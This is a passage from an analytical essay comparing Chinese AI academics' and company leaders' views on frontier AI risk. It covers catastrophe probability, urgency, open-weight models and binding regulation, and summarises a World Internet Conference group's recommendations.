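The writing group divides the risks of frontier AI into five kinds, from crime and false information to catastrophe. It thinks crime, false information and failures in important systems are the most pressing today because they are already doing harm. It considers catastrophic risk less well understood, with both the likelihood of a disaster and the conditions that could set one off still uncertain.

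A company that followed the writing group's advice would still work on catastrophic risk before it had seen a catastrophe. The group ranks situations by how urgent they are and how bad the result could be. Fraud spreads quickly but each case is fairly limited, so the priority is to respond fast and contain it. Damage to employment builds up slowly, so there is time to watch and adjust. If harm could be both urgent and hard to reverse, the developer should test for dangerous abilities before release and keep a way to shut the system down.

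The group's five recommendations are mostly about getting countries to do these things together:

- **Evaluation:** make the results of safety tests comparable, so that others can review them.
- **Verification:** check whether companies and governments keep their safety promises.
- **Incidents:** report failures and respond to them jointly.
- **Agents and open models:** detect problems early and be able to trace who is responsible.
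- **Capacity:** give more countries the tools and methods to do all this.

The incident recommendation addresses a gap the group found when it examined 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting accidents and near misses. The same was true of arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source models.

The group writes that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it can control superintelligence. It wants developers to be cautious about research that could lead to superintelligence until they have shown that it is safe. Three of the contributors came from Eddie Wu's cloud division, but Wu set no such condition in his 2025 speech on building superintelligence.

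### How the two groups compare

Comparing these academics with the company leaders as if each group were a fair sample would be misleading. Zeng and Yao are well known partly because they warn about AI, and people regularly ask them about it, whereas reporters more often ask Wu about revenue. Counting public statements would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two groups and miss anyone who worries in private.

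Politics affects both groups. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* notes that sensible people in China avoid contradicting the party, and that some repeat messages from officials. But scholars have considerable freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind. Much of what the essay quotes comes from Chinese speeches to Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not trying to fool foreigners. Still, the essay suggests that some experts may comment on safety to look farsighted, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little of substance to add.

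| Question | Academics and advisers | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Yao: certain if nobody acts; Zeng: extinction is possible; the World Internet Conference group: uncertain | No estimates; Li doubts AGI will exist, Wu is optimistic |
| How urgent is it? | Zhang Hongjiang: move resources to safety today; Gao: don't hold back AI over one concern | None has called for slowing current work |
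| Are open weights dangerous? | Divided; Fu defends openness, the World Internet Conference group wants better oversight | Mostly in favour when it suits the business; Zhipu once delayed a release over safety |
| Should rules be binding? | Zhang Hongjiang wants cross-border supervision, Gong compulsory incident reports, Gao narrow restrictions | Li wants regulators half a step behind; Zhang Peng signed a call for a prohibition |

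#### Probability

In these statements, none of the academics gives a number for the chance of a catastrophe. Yao comes closest, but he was describing what would happen if nobody did anything. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely if nobody acts and 2% likely if people do, and who is 95% confident that people will act, would put the overall chance at about 6%. Yao could therefore be nearly certain that inaction would lead to catastrophe and still be fairly hopeful.

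Wu's optimism might rest on the same belief that people will act in time, but only Yao says that they must.

#### Urgency

The academics are more worried than the company leaders, but not because they expect powerful AI sooner. Huang has consistently predicted AGI for around 2045, while Liang Wenfeng and Zhang Peng have both suggested that very powerful AI could come much sooner. By their own forecasts, Liang and Zhang have more reason than Huang to hurry with safety work.

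Company leaders may be calmer partly because they imagine something less extreme. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, and a machine about as clever as a person sounds easier to supervise than Yao's new species. This explanation doesn't fit Wu, though, who made superintelligence the subject of a keynote.

Xu Zhijun of Huawei gave another explanation, that Chinese developers are too far behind to perceive the danger. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with him on that point. But Yao and Xue, who don't run a leading AI company, saw a danger years ago by thinking about where the technology was going, and Zhang Hongjiang learned from an accident at someone else's company.

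#### Open weights

Company leaders would find more academic support on open models than on the other questions. Fu acknowledged in a 2025 article that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also helps people find problems. She was disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the International AI Safety Report and has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese scientists who attended the Beijing dialogue in 2024 also discussed at a public event whether open or closed models were safer.

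Fu's argument is hard to reconcile with the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris the same week, which calls for the ability to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Openness may help researchers discover that a model is dangerous, but by then nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

#### Binding rules

The academics differ most from the company leaders in supporting binding rules. Zhang Hongjiang's proposed cross-border supervision would give outsiders power over what a company builds, whereas the company leaders have mostly accepted voluntary promises. Even Gong, who opposed letting a few executives slow AI down, would require companies to report their accidents. None of the six leaders has proposed mandatory reporting in the remarks discussed so far.

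Zhang Peng is the exception, because the call he signed is stricter than the World Internet Conference report that the academics led. The report asks developers to approach superintelligence cautiously until they have established that it is safe, so Zhipu could decide for itself that it had been cautious enough. Under the call, it would have to persuade scientists and the public first.
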